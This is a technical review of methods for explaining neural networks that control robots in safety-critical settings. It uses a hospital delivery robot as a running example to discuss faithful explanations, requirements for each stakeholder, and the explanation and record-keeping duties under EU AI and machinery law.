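# Explaining the neural networks that control robots in safety-critical use: requirements, methods and tests

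## How neural networks control robots and what it means to explain them

Neural networks now control many robots. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts using example data. The rules it follows are not written down, so people can't look them up when the robot does something unexpected. Explaining the network means giving people an account of why the robot acted as it did on one occasion, or of how it acts in general. This matters most where a wrong movement can injure someone. A typical case is a hospital delivery robot, which carries medicines and samples along busy corridors and must slow down for people.

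### One control step

A robot repeatedly reads its sensors, computes an action and carries it out. The function that turns readings into actions is the policy. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes π(s) = a for a policy that always returns the same action a in the same situation s, and π(a|s) for one that assigns a probability to each possible action.

Suppose the delivery robot's camera records a corridor with a nurse in it. The image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel's colour. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The results are the layer's activations. The next layer does the same to those activations with its own weights, and so on to the last layer, which outputs an action, such as a forward speed of 0.4 metres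 per second and a slight turn to the left. Ordinary control software then drives the motors until the wheels reach that speed.

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same chain in formulas. An encoder E turns the input w (images, a written instruction, the robot's own joint positions) into the first table of activations, X₀ = E(w). Each layer T computes a new table from the one before, so X₁ = T₁(X₀), X₂ = T₂(X₁), and so on up to the last layer, L. The action is a function of these tables, a = φ(X₁, …, X_L). In some networks the action depends only on the last table, X_L.

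The networks that control robots vary greatly in size. *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making* (Sagar, Taparia and colleagues, 2024) studies a small wheeled robot whose network has two outputs, "obstacle" and "free", and an arm whose network turns about twenty readings into seven numbers: three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA, by contrast, has seven billion parameters, according to *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026). Large networks often return several actions per computation. LingBot-VLA 2.0, in the same study, returns fifty, of which the robot executes ten. At 20 steps a second, the rate of the study's physical arm, ten actions take half a second, during which the robot moves on the basis of old readings.

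### Modular systems, end-to-end networks and VLAs

Engineers can organise the steps from image to motor command in different ways. In a modular system, one component detects people, another predicts where they will walk, and a planner chooses a path and a speed. Each component passes on a result that people can read, such as "person, three metres ahead, moving left". If the robot fails to slow, the log of these results will usually show whether the detector missed the nurse or the planner chose too high a speed anyway. But the detector is often a neural network, and the reason it missed her may remain unclear.

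An end-to-end network handles every step from sensor readings to commands, and one training procedure adjusts all of it together. It need not produce a list of detected people for an engineer to inspect. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), an experimental study on a UR5 robot arm, lists this loss of transparency as a drawback of the design. In return, engineers hope for a robot that transfers knowledge from one task to another and needs less new data for each.

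A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large network that takes camera images and written instructions and outputs robot actions, sometimes with written reasoning. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) defines it as "a vision-language model with actions attached". The vision-language model learns from images and text on the internet, and the VLA then learns movements from recorded robot demonstrations. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) traces the history of early VLAs such as RT-2, which output each movement as a string of text tokens. Newer ones such as π0.5 have a separate network, the action expert, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a smooth movement.

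The random start lets the network sample one way of doing the task instead of averaging several. People who demonstrate the task may steer round a parked bed on the left or on the right, and a network that learned the average of the two would steer into the bed. However, sampling also means that the same image can lead to different actions on different runs, so an explanation of one run may not fit the next.

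Some systems combine the designs. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains the network behind its driverless cars end to end on camera, lidar and radar data, but the network also outputs readable items such as objects and road layout. A separate onboard layer checks each planned trajectory.

### Learned policies in use in 2026

Neural networks now control fleets of working robots, though as recently as 2024 Sagar and colleagues wrote that few networks ran on real robots, and that most of those detected objects and left the choice of action to other software. Waymo (2026) reports over 270 million miles of fully autonomous driving up to the end of June 2026. Nomagic (2026) has deployed VLAs in warehouses for the Swiss online retailer Brack.Alltron. *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (2026), an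 article in Fortune, reports the company's claim that its first deployed VLA had roughly halved calls for human help. Physical Intelligence (2026), which makes π0.5 and its successors, describes customers' robots that fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat and pack orders in warehouses. One packing robot ran a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with remote staff to step in when the model failed.

Diligent Robotics operates Moxi, a wheeled robot with an arm, in more than 25 US hospitals. According to a case study by AWS, its cloud supplier, Moxi robots have made over 1.3 million deliveries. Diligent Robotics (2025) announced that it was developing an end-to-end action model for navigation and manipulation, and AWS describes the training of a VLA for Moxi. In August Diligent Robotics (2026) began to roll out a new version with a "World Model" that learns from the fleet's experience. Neither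 company specifies in these accounts how much of Moxi's speed near people is determined by a learned policy and how much by conventional software, which is the first thing anyone approving the robot would need to ask.

### Why the weights do not explain the network

A black-box network is a network whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose computation they cannot follow, even with access to its weights. An engineer who has the weights can repeat every multiplication by hand and still not know what the numbers represent. No single weight stands for "person". The information that a nurse is in the corridor lies in a pattern across many activations, each of which also contributes to other patterns. Weber and Wermter (2020), in *Integrating Intrinsic and Extrinsic Explainability*, contrast such distributed representations with the symbols of a classical planner, whose goals and rules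 a person can read.

Knowing the training data is not enough to tell what a network has learned either. Sagar and colleagues trained their wheeled robot to avoid an orange box, using 175 images of the obstacle and 175 of free floor, until the network classified every validation image correctly. They then showed the training images to 20 engineering students with experience of neural networks, described the architecture and asked what the network had learned. Many of the students guessed that it separated orange from everything else. Tests on the activations suggested that it separated dark from light instead, and its confidence changed when the researchers varied the brightness of the box. The two rules gave the same answers on the validation images but would give different answers in a room with a pale obstacle.

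Researchers can recover some of what a network computes. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted linear formulas to the activations of four VLAs and used them to read out information about the robot's state and its upcoming action. Finding a quantity in the activations does not by itself prove that the action depends on it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) still calls the internal mechanisms of VLAs "largely a black box".

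### What an explanation can be

An explanation may concern one action ("The robot slowed at 10:42 because of the nurse at the left edge of the image") or the policy's general behaviour ("The robot slows for anyone within three metres, but late for people in wheelchairs"). Saulières, whose survey covers more than 250 papers, adds a target between the two, a sequence of actions such as one approach to a lift. Weber and Wermter warn that a robot's ability to explain one decision does not guarantee that it will decide the same way in a similar situation. For example, the nurse at 10:42 may have been pushing a dark trolley, and the robot might not slow for a nurse without one.

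A post-hoc explanation is an account of a network's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. One example is a heat map of the pixels that most affected the slowdown. A readable model is one that a person can follow directly. For example, a small decision tree could set the delivery robot's speed. If the nearest person is closer than two metres, the robot drives at 0.3 metres per second. Otherwise, it drives at 0.6 metres per second if a door ahead is opening and 1.0 if not. An engineer can explain any speed by pointing to the branch that produced it.

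A decision tree can be either a robot's policy or an explanation of that policy, and confusing the two is dangerous. Saulières lists ten works that learn a tree as the policy and seventeen that train a tree to imitate an existing policy. An imitation tree becomes the policy if it replaces the network on the robot. If the network stays in control, the tree is only a post-hoc explanation, and it misleads wherever the two disagree. Even a tree that controls the robot may not be fully interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to verify. For example, the tree above relies on the distance to the nearest person, which may come from a black-box detector.

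Some recent networks fall outside this division. *LM-X* (2026) presents a VLA that estimates its progress, the actions up to the next event and the reliability of its commands while it runs. The first two estimates feed into the action and are therefore part of control. This makes them a better starting point for an explanation than a commentary added afterwards, but it doesn't show how strongly the action depends on them.

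Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguished faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the action, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose the network slows the delivery robot because of a dark floor mat, but a separate text generator displays "Slowing for the person ahead" on its screen. There is a person ahead, so the staff accept the explanation. It is plausible but unfaithful, and in a corridor without a mat the robot may not slow for a person at all. A printout of the activations that produced the decision would be faithful, but the staff couldn't use it.

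Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when the stakes are high, such as when a judge relies on a program's prediction of reoffending. They add that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by how good it looks, since anyone who understood the network well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that each test relies on its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, and they propose asking how faithful it is, and for which tasks and inputs.

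A network's written reasoning needs particular care because it reads so well. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of reasoning in driving networks, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action. According to *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (2026), timestamped logs of what the software did, including safety interventions and changes of state, are stronger evidence of what happened than a model's own account.

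### What makes robots harder to explain than image classifiers

Many explanation methods were developed for image classifiers, which choose one label, such as "zebra", from a fixed list, so it is clear what needs explaining. When a robot's network outputs a speed of 0.43 metres per second, someone must first define the behaviour to be explained. Sagar and colleagues define behaviours as conditions on the output, for example an arm that moves right and down while its gripper is more than half open. For the delivery robot, "slowing down" might mean that the commanded speed falls by a third within half a second. Sagar and colleagues also doubt that highlighted pixels help much in robotics. If a method highlights a car, an engineer still does not know whether its colour or its type mattered.

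A robot's action changes its next reading, whereas a classifier's answer has no effect on the next photograph. Buurmeijer and colleagues therefore treat a run as a sequence of pairs, (w₀, a₀), (w₁, a₁) and so on, in which each action helps determine the next input. If the delivery robot brakes a little late, it ends up closer to the nurse than it ever was in training, and its next action may be worse. An action that looked harmless may thus cause a collision several seconds later. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, lists such compounding errors among the main obstacles to reliable use.

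The network also responds to several inputs at once, such as camera images, distance readings, wheel speeds and perhaps an instruction to hurry. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) argues that each input affects later states and actions, so researchers have to change the input while the robot runs and follow what happens, rather than examine a single frame.

There is also little time to read an explanation while a robot is moving. In results collected by Tang and colleagues, OneVL, a driving network that compresses its reasoning into a few internal vectors, took 4.46 seconds, against 6.58 seconds for a version with the reasoning written out. A person walks about nine metres in the longer of those times. A wrong label on a photograph hurts nobody until someone acts on it, but a robot that fails to slow down may hit a nurse before anyone can read an explanation. Explanations can inform the decision to deploy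 a robot and the inquiry after an accident, but protection in the moment has to come from something faster, such as an emergency stop.

### The safety case and the assessor

The assessor is the person or body that judges whether the robot may go into service. The assessor bases this decision on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the delivery robot, the stated use might be "carrying closed containers along the ward corridors of one hospital, at no more than one metre per second". One claim in the argument would be that the robot slows in time for every person in its path, and the evidence would include test runs, the properties of the brakes and the behaviour of any independent safety system.

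An explanation can provide information that test runs do not. Suppose a hospital robot slowed for staff in all 10,000 test runs, but the staff always wore dark blue. The results would be the same whether the network responds to people or to dark shapes. An assessor could use a faithful explanation to find out which it is before the hospital switches to white uniforms, when a robot that responds to dark shapes might fail to slow for staff.

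## Stating who needs an explanation and what it must let them decide

A hospital that wants to buy the delivery robot might put two requirements in the contract: "The robot's decisions must be explainable to staff" and "The robot shall show the true reason for every decision in real time, for example as a heat map, to improve safety and trust." Neither would help the hospital reject a bad robot, because no test could prove that the maker had violated the requirement.

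In the first sentence, "staff" could mean a porter or a software engineer, and "explainable" has no threshold, so the maker could hand over a manual and claim to have complied. The second sentence gives no way to tell a true reason from a false one, so any heat map would satisfy it. "In real time" could mean a tenth of a second or five seconds. Safety and trust are also separate goals, and a plausible but unfaithful heat map could increase trust while reducing safety.

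Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, surveyed 20 practitioners and drew up ten properties of a well-written explainability requirement. Each requirement should use measurable terms, have one goal, and state the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome. Requirements can still be vague when software helps with the wording. One in the study, which an engineer wrote with a language model, called for explanations to "make the user interface of the mathematics app easier to understand", but did not specify which parts confused people, when to show the explanations or how to check the result.

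Vehicle safety engineers have the same trouble. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight practitioners at Daimler Truck to think aloud while they collected, wrote and checked explainability requirements for a driver-assistance system called Active Side Guard Assist. The participants disagreed about what an explanation was. In brainstorming, they drifted towards performance and safety, which they knew how to measure. When checking the requirements, they often discussed the wording rather than whether an explanation would help anyone make a decision. This is a small, preliminary study at one company, but it shows how starting with a vague idea of an explanation makes it impossible to check the requirements later.

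*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) treats explainability as a "high-level meta-requirement" that engineers must break into smaller requirements. Engineers can do this by listing who will receive an explanation and what each person must decide.

### Linking people to purposes

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, start from why people want explanations. They distinguish eight groups, from patients and expert users to insurers and courts, and six purposes: clarity, compliance, confidence, consent and control, challenge, and continual improvement. The purpose helps determine when the explanation is needed and whether it should cover one output or the whole model, and both of these narrow the choice of method. A regulator approving a system, for example, seeks confidence and compliance, and needs an explanation of the whole model before deployment.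 An accident investigator needs an explanation of the single event as well. McDermid and colleagues drew these categories from their work with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical studies to confirm them.

The roboticist Alan Winfield argued in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017) that an elderly person does not need to understand her care robot as well as the engineer who repairs it. In *IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper on a draft transparency standard, Winfield, Booth and colleagues separate the needs of users, bystanders and the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers. They also argue that transparency is testable if engineers express it as thresholds for each group. A user might be able to ask "What would you do if I fell down?", while a certifier might receive the source code and the history of the training data.

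### The engineer and the assessor

Suppose the delivery robot fails to slow for a man in a wheelchair, and an engineer must decide what to repair. If the training data contains hardly any wheelchair users, she should collect more examples of them. If the network's early layers respond to the wheelchair but the later layers do not, she may have to change how she trains it. She therefore needs to know which layer or which data caused the failure. She has hours or days to find out, and a few wrong leads are acceptable because she will test each repair anyway.

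Researchers have built tools for both halves of her question. Agia uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training demonstration contributed to a deployed policy's successes and failures. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* splits a policy's activations into separate features and tracks how they behave in the lead-up to a failure. Such output suits specialists. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* reports interviews with 14 practitioners at 11 companies. To understand how models work, they often used SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output, but they typically adopted tailored approaches for other stakeholders.

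The assessor has to approve the robot, restrict its use or refuse it. This decision concerns the robot's general behaviour, and a good test score can hide differences that matter. McDermid and colleagues compared two networks that predicted whether intensive-care patients would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Their accuracy was similar, at 86.5% and 87.1%, but an explanation method called DeepLIFT indicated that age and gender had almost no effect on the first network's predictions and more effect on the second's. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, since other inputs can carry the same information. A regulator could still use the explanation to decide what to investigate next.

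Regulators have described what they expect in general terms. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a September 2024 workshop with six UK regulatory and assurance bodies, including the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Civil Aviation Authority. Participants wanted documents that describe the robot's decision-making, proof that operators can intervene, and tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent. They also wanted the amount of evidence to match the complexity of the robot's function.

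An assessor may also want to know what the robot will refuse to do. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, imagine an inspector who asks a rover in a nuclear waste store, "why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The rover tries out the instruction internally, finds that the waypoint is too close to a storage drum and reports the rule that forbids it. The rover can answer this way because a logical program with readable beliefs and plans makes its decisions. A neural policy has no such rules to consult, so the assessor has to stage the forbidden situation, in simulation or in an empty corridor, and watch what the robot does.

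### The operator

A porter or remote operator watching the delivery robot must decide whether to stop it, and needs a different explanation from the one an engineer needs. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a semi-autonomous car that does not slow for a cyclist. The engineer needs a detailed record of the car's decision-making, while the driver only needs to know that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so that she can brake.

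The display can mark only the people and objects the network is responding to, so if the network misses a cyclist, the driver has to notice that the cyclist is unmarked. For the hospital robot, a useful display would mark each person the robot is going to slow for, so that the operator can spot anyone without a mark.

An operator has very little time to act on an explanation while the robot is moving. If the robot drives at 1 metre per second towards a nurse who is walking towards it at 1.4, the gap closes at 2.4 metres per second. They would meet in about 0.8 seconds from two metres apart, and in about 4.2 seconds from ten. Starting from ten metres, an operator who took two seconds to understand the display would have another 1.3 seconds before the gap fell to two metres. Luckcuck and colleagues accordingly suggest giving less detail in emergencies, and McDermid and colleagues doubt that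 explanations during driving would be useful to drivers at all. If a trial with hospital staff confirmed that doubt, the hospital should drop the display and rely on automatic protection.

### The investigator and the court

After a collision, an investigator looks for the cause to prevent another. A court has to decide who is liable, which may require different facts. In *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger start from what a claimant has to prove. A claimant suing the producer generally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. For example, a sensor may have failed, or the producer may not have trained the system enough for the place where it worked. A claimant suing the user generally has to show that the user breached a duty, so the court may ask when the user could rely on the system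 and whether they could override it.

Some of this evidence comes from outside the network. Buiten and colleagues note that courts may need "second-order explanations", accounts of what the producer told users and certifiers about the system before the accident. Courts may also want the failure rate of the whole fleet. If the maker knew that its robots often failed to detect wheelchair users and did not warn the hospital, a court could learn more from that fact than from an analysis of the network's layers. Buiten and colleagues accept that a court can sometimes assign liability without knowing exactly what happened inside the system. But they would require producers to explain how they dealt with AI's unpredictability, rather than let them escape liability by pleading that nobody understands it.

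Causes are harder to establish because, as Buiten and colleagues warn, current techniques do not reliably separate them from correlations. A counterfactual explanation identifies an input that would have had to be different for the robot to act differently. For example, "The robot would have slowed if the corridor had been brighter" might indicate a fault in the network, or only that people in the training recordings usually stood in bright corridors.

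People affected by accidents also ask about more than the final movement. For *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs*, Patel (2026) interviewed 26 people, including drivers, pedestrians, legal experts, first responders and AI developers, about crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot disengaged shortly before the car hit a stationary emergency vehicle. Patel grouped their questions into those about perception, steering and braking, warning and disengagement, and the design and training of the model. Patel concludes that an explanation must be technically accurate, but that whether it is adequate depends mainly on the recipient's context and how they intend to use it.

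### The legislator

A legislator decides what to demand of every maker, including makers of robots that do not exist yet. Beaudouin and colleagues propose three steps for choosing an explanation. The first is to establish the context, which includes who the audience is, how much expertise and time it has, the possible harm, the regulations, and the operational need. The second is to examine the available techniques, and the third is to choose the form and level of explanation in view of the cost.

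They identify seven drawbacks. Explanations take effort to design, may reduce accuracy, require stored logs, can expose trade secrets, can conflict with security and other policies, commit the decision-maker to the same rule in future, and may slow innovation. In a hospital, for example, stored logs might include camera recordings from a ward corridor, which could help an investigator reconstruct a collision but also show patients. A legislator could require robots to keep only the minutes before a collision or an emergency stop. This would protect patients better, but engineers would lose the recordings of near misses that they want to study.

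Beaudouin and colleagues hold that explanations are worth requiring only if the benefits to society exceed these costs, and that greater potential harm justifies greater expense. They admit that people often cannot quantify the benefits and suggest scoring them instead. This leaves room for disagreement, but legislators must still name the harm that each explanation is supposed to reduce. This approach also counts against a law that prescribes one technique. McDermid and colleagues expect networks and explanation methods to change too quickly for anyone to codify the choice of method soon. A law requiring heat maps might still be in force when better methods exist. Legislators could leave the method open by requiring makers to show what their robots respond to.

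### Finding out what people need

Hospitals and makers cannot work out these needs without consulting the people who will use the explanations. According to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), there is no standard practice for eliciting explainability requirements, and a literature review that found 30 proposed practices concluded that most had never been tried in a real project. Asking people whether they would like an explanation is a poor start. Obaidi and colleagues describe a "why-not mentality", in which people say yes because they cannot think of a disadvantage.

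Starting from an incident works better. Luckcuck and colleagues describe an earlier study that presented 16 people from the nuclear sector with scenarios and asked what they would want to know. A hospital could show porters a recording of a near miss, stop it before the outcome, and ask what they would do next and what information would change their minds. The answers also determine what the robot must record, since it cannot answer a question later if it did not log the relevant data. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) offers a dataset of users' questions to help developers decide what to log.

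### A template for the hospital robot

The requirement for the robot's behaviour has to come first. A neural network sets the robot's speed and direction, and a separate laser scanner cuts the power to the wheels if anything comes within half a metre, whatever the network's output.

Whenever a person is within 2 metres of the front of the robot, the robot's speed half a second later must be at most 0.3 metres per second. If it brakes steadily from its full speed of 1 metre per second, it travels about 0.33 metres in that half second. A nurse walking towards it covers 0.7 metres, which leaves just under 1 metre between them. Testers should measure the distance with their own tracking equipment, because the robot's log may show an empty corridor when the network has missed someone. They should also record whether the network or the scanner slowed the robot, or they may attribute braking to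 the network that the scanner triggered.

A requirement for an explanation needs seven entries: the recipient, the decision, the question, whether it concerns one action or general behaviour, the time available, the tolerated error and the required evidence. The table gives these for the five recipients. The numbers are illustrative, and a real hospital would derive its own from a risk assessment.

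| | Engineer | Assessor | Operator | Investigator or court | Legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | What to repair | Approve, restrict or refuse | Stop the robot or let it continue | Which cause to assign, and who is liable | What to demand of all makers |
| Question | Which layer or data caused the miss? | Does slowing depend on the person or on the corridor's lighting? | Will the robot slow for the person ahead? | Would it have slowed without the suspected fault? | Can an outside laboratory check what makes such robots slow? |
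| One action or general behaviour | One miss, then similar cases | General behaviour | One action | One action and the fleet's record | General behaviour of a class of robots |
| Time available | Two days | Six weeks | Two seconds | Months | A year or more |
| Tolerated error | 2 in 10 suggested causes are wrong | 1% of predictions are wrong | The display marks 1 person in 1,000 for whom the robot then fails to slow | The result fails to appear in 2 of 20 replays | Two laboratories disagree about 1 robot in 20 |
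| Required evidence | The miss disappears after the repair but not after an unrelated change | Staged approaches that vary only the person or only the light | Comparison of the display with measured speed, and a trial with staff | Sensor logs, and replays without the suspected fault | Trials of the same test on several makers' robots |

The assessor has good reason to ask about lighting. Suppose motion sensors switch on the corridor lights whenever somebody walks in. People then nearly always appear in bright corridors in the training recordings, and a network could learn to slow for brightness. As with the staff in dark blue, ordinary tests would not reveal this, because a tester who walks towards the robot also turns on the lights. To find out whether the robot slows for people or for brightness, the assessor needs to test it with a person in a dim corridor and in a bright corridor with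 nobody there.

### Evidence that fits the question

The form of the evidence matters as much as its quality. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip maker NVIDIA, derives 19 criteria from four safety documents that apply to self-driving cars. It then assesses whether the output of six types of explanation method could in principle satisfy each criterion. One criterion requires a directed path from an input condition to the dangerous behaviour. SHAP cannot provide that path, however carefully it is computed, because it returns a ranked list of inputs. In one case, a change in brightness caused a driving network to fail, but SHAP ranked that change eighth. A list that ranked "person" first and "lighting" fourth would likewise leave the hospital's assessor unsure whether the robot slows in dim light.

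The verdicts of Priyadershi and colleagues depend on reading the standards' demand for causal evidence as a demand for evidence from interventions. They acknowledge that other readings would favour particular methods less. An explanation can also take the right form and still be wrong. When they fitted a causal graph to data from 1,996 driving clips, it linked only three of seven types of disturbance to a change in the car's path, while a direct comparison of clean and disturbed clips found effects for all seven. For the lighting question, the assessor can make such a direct comparison by changing the light and leaving the person where she is.

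With these entries, the hospital can replace "must be explainable" with a requirement that a maker can fail to meet: "Before approval, the maker shall give the assessor a written account of what makes the robot slow in the ward corridors. In staged approaches selected by the assessor, including some in which only the person or only the lighting changes, predictions based on the account of whether the robot slows shall be wrong in no more than 1% of cases, at 95% confidence."

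The last figures determine how much testing the maker must do. If the explanation is wrong in a share p of approaches, the chance that it predicts n independent approaches correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 this falls below 5% at n = 299, so the maker needs 299 approaches without a wrong prediction. If one prediction is wrong, it needs 473 approaches in total. The approaches must differ in people, clothing, lighting and position, because 299 video frames of a single approach by one nurse amount to little more than one test.

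This requirement applies only to the explanation, so the assessor must judge the robot separately. For example, a maker might report that its robot slows for people on foot but not for people in wheelchairs, and every test in which someone approaches the robot might confirm this. The explanation would then meet the requirement, but the assessor would have good reason to refuse the robot.

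## What the law requires for machinery and road vehicles

The hospital and the maker can agree in their contract on whatever explanation they choose, but the maker must also obey the law wherever it sells the robot. The law rarely requires anyone to explain a neural network, though it imposes several other duties that people easily mistake for a duty to explain.

A duty to explain a decision would require someone to tell a nurse why the robot failed to slow for her. A duty to inform users covers matters such as how to stop the robot and where it works badly. A duty to keep records lets an authority find out later what the robot detected and which software it ran. A duty to prove safety requires the maker to show that the robot is unlikely to injure anyone. A maker could meet the last three duties without knowing why the robot's network slowed for one nurse and not for another.

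### The AI Act and the people its articles protect

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains all four duties, mostly for high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. A system is also high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself the product, and one of the laws in Annex I requires an outside body to assess that product.

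To help authorities establish whether a system is safe, Article 11 requires its maker to write technical documentation that includes the system's general logic and main design choices. As worded in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, this file must give national authorities and notified bodies (organisations that states designate to assess products) the information they need to assess compliance "in a clear and comprehensive form". Small and medium-sized makers may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. Article 11 does not entitle the hospital or an injured nurse to see the file.

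Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically throughout its life, so that the maker, the user and the authorities can spot risky situations. Article 19 requires the maker to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A log entry might give the time, the speed and the distance to the nearest detected person, but Article 12 does not require it to include a reason for the speed.

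Article 13 protects deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. The system must be transparent enough for them to interpret its output and use it properly, and its instructions must describe its accuracy and known risks. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a maker whose network has no such ability could argue that this requirement does not apply.

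Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. These abilities are meant to help the overseer protect anyone the system might harm. For the delivery robot, a stop button and training would partly meet these requirements.

Only *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (European Union, 2024) gives individuals a right to an explanation. A person can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and for the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects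 on the person, and the person must consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where no other Union law already provides it.

A nurse hit by the robot could not use the right to an explanation in Article 86, because delivering medicines is not a use listed in Annex III and the hospital made no decision about her based on the network's output. Even a rejected job applicant, who could use this right, might learn how the recruiter weighed a score but not how the network computed it.

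### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amending Regulation, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postpones most of these duties. The high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The EU's stated reasons include delays in developing technical standards and appointing national authorities.

The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the article depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which do not apply until December 2027. Anyone who claims the right to an explanation before then may face a dispute about whether they can use that right yet.

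For robot makers, a change to Annex I of the AI Act matters more. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A of the annex, but apply to products in Section B mainly through each sector's own law. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, which already covered road vehicles. Articles 11 to 14 will therefore not apply directly to the delivery robot's network.

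To fill the gap, the European Commission must use delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. This annex is unrelated to Annex III of the AI Act. The delegated acts must reflect the relevant parts of Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which include rules on documentation, logs, transparency and oversight. They must also reflect Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, on quality management, log storage, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

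The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend this by another two, so the Commission would have to send them the text by about 2 April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. That would leave makers almost no time to redesign a robot, so they need to see drafts much earlier. Until the Commission has adopted or referenced standards on AI for machinery, a high-risk system that meets the AI Act's standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding machinery requirements.

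Articles 86 and 25 are among those missing from the Commission's list. Without Article 86, the Commission does not have to give injured people a right to an explanation. Article 25 obliges companies that supply AI models for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. Because that article is missing too, a robot maker that buys a VLA from another company should secure access to the weights, and to information about the training data, in its own contract. Otherwise, it may be unable to answer an assessor's questions about the network.

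The amount of explanation required under the new rules will depend on how the Commission rewrites Articles 13 and 14 for machines. A requirement that operators can "interpret the output" might require substantial explanation from a program that recommends a medical test, but it is harder to apply to a controller that outputs a stream of wheel speeds.

### What operators, users and authorities receive under the Machinery Regulation

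The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Robots placed on the market before that date remain under the directive. The regulation covers machines with a drive system and moving parts, including the delivery robot, but generally excludes motor vehicles.

Annex III of the Regulation comes closest to requiring a robot to explain its actions. Section 1.1.6 covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, makers must adapt such a machine to communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible manner, "such as what it is going to do and why".

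This duty covers only planned actions, so it does not oblige anyone to explain a collision afterwards. The information must go to operators, whom the Regulation defines as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A porter who loads the robot is an operator, but a nurse who meets it in the corridor is not. The same provision does, however, require the machine to respond adequately to people.

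The Regulation also sets no test for whether the stated reason is true. The message "Slowing for the person ahead" gives an action and a reason in plain words even when it is unfaithful, as in the floor-mat example. A notified body could object that such a message misleads operators, but only after finding the error. The maker could also rely on a general principle in Annex III, under which a maker must approach a requirement's objective as far as possible if the state of the art does not allow the machine to meet it. A hospital that wants faithful reasons should therefore write its own test into the contract.

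Other provisions in Annex III may help the hospital more. The maker must supply instructions that describe the residual risks. If the maker knows that the robot slows late for people in wheelchairs, it should say so in these instructions. Where applicable, the user must also be able to test the machine's safety functions, and the maker must supply any special equipment and test procedures needed. Staff could use such a procedure to check whether the robot still slows in a dim corridor after a software update.

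Section 1.2.1 sets out the duty to keep records. For self-evolving machines with varying levels of autonomy, makers must enable recording of data on the "safety related decision-making process" of software that ensures a safety function, and these data must remain available for one year. For control systems in general, a log of interventions and of later versions of the safety software must cover five years from each upload. Both sets of records serve only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and the Regulation does not give an injured nurse or her lawyer access to them.

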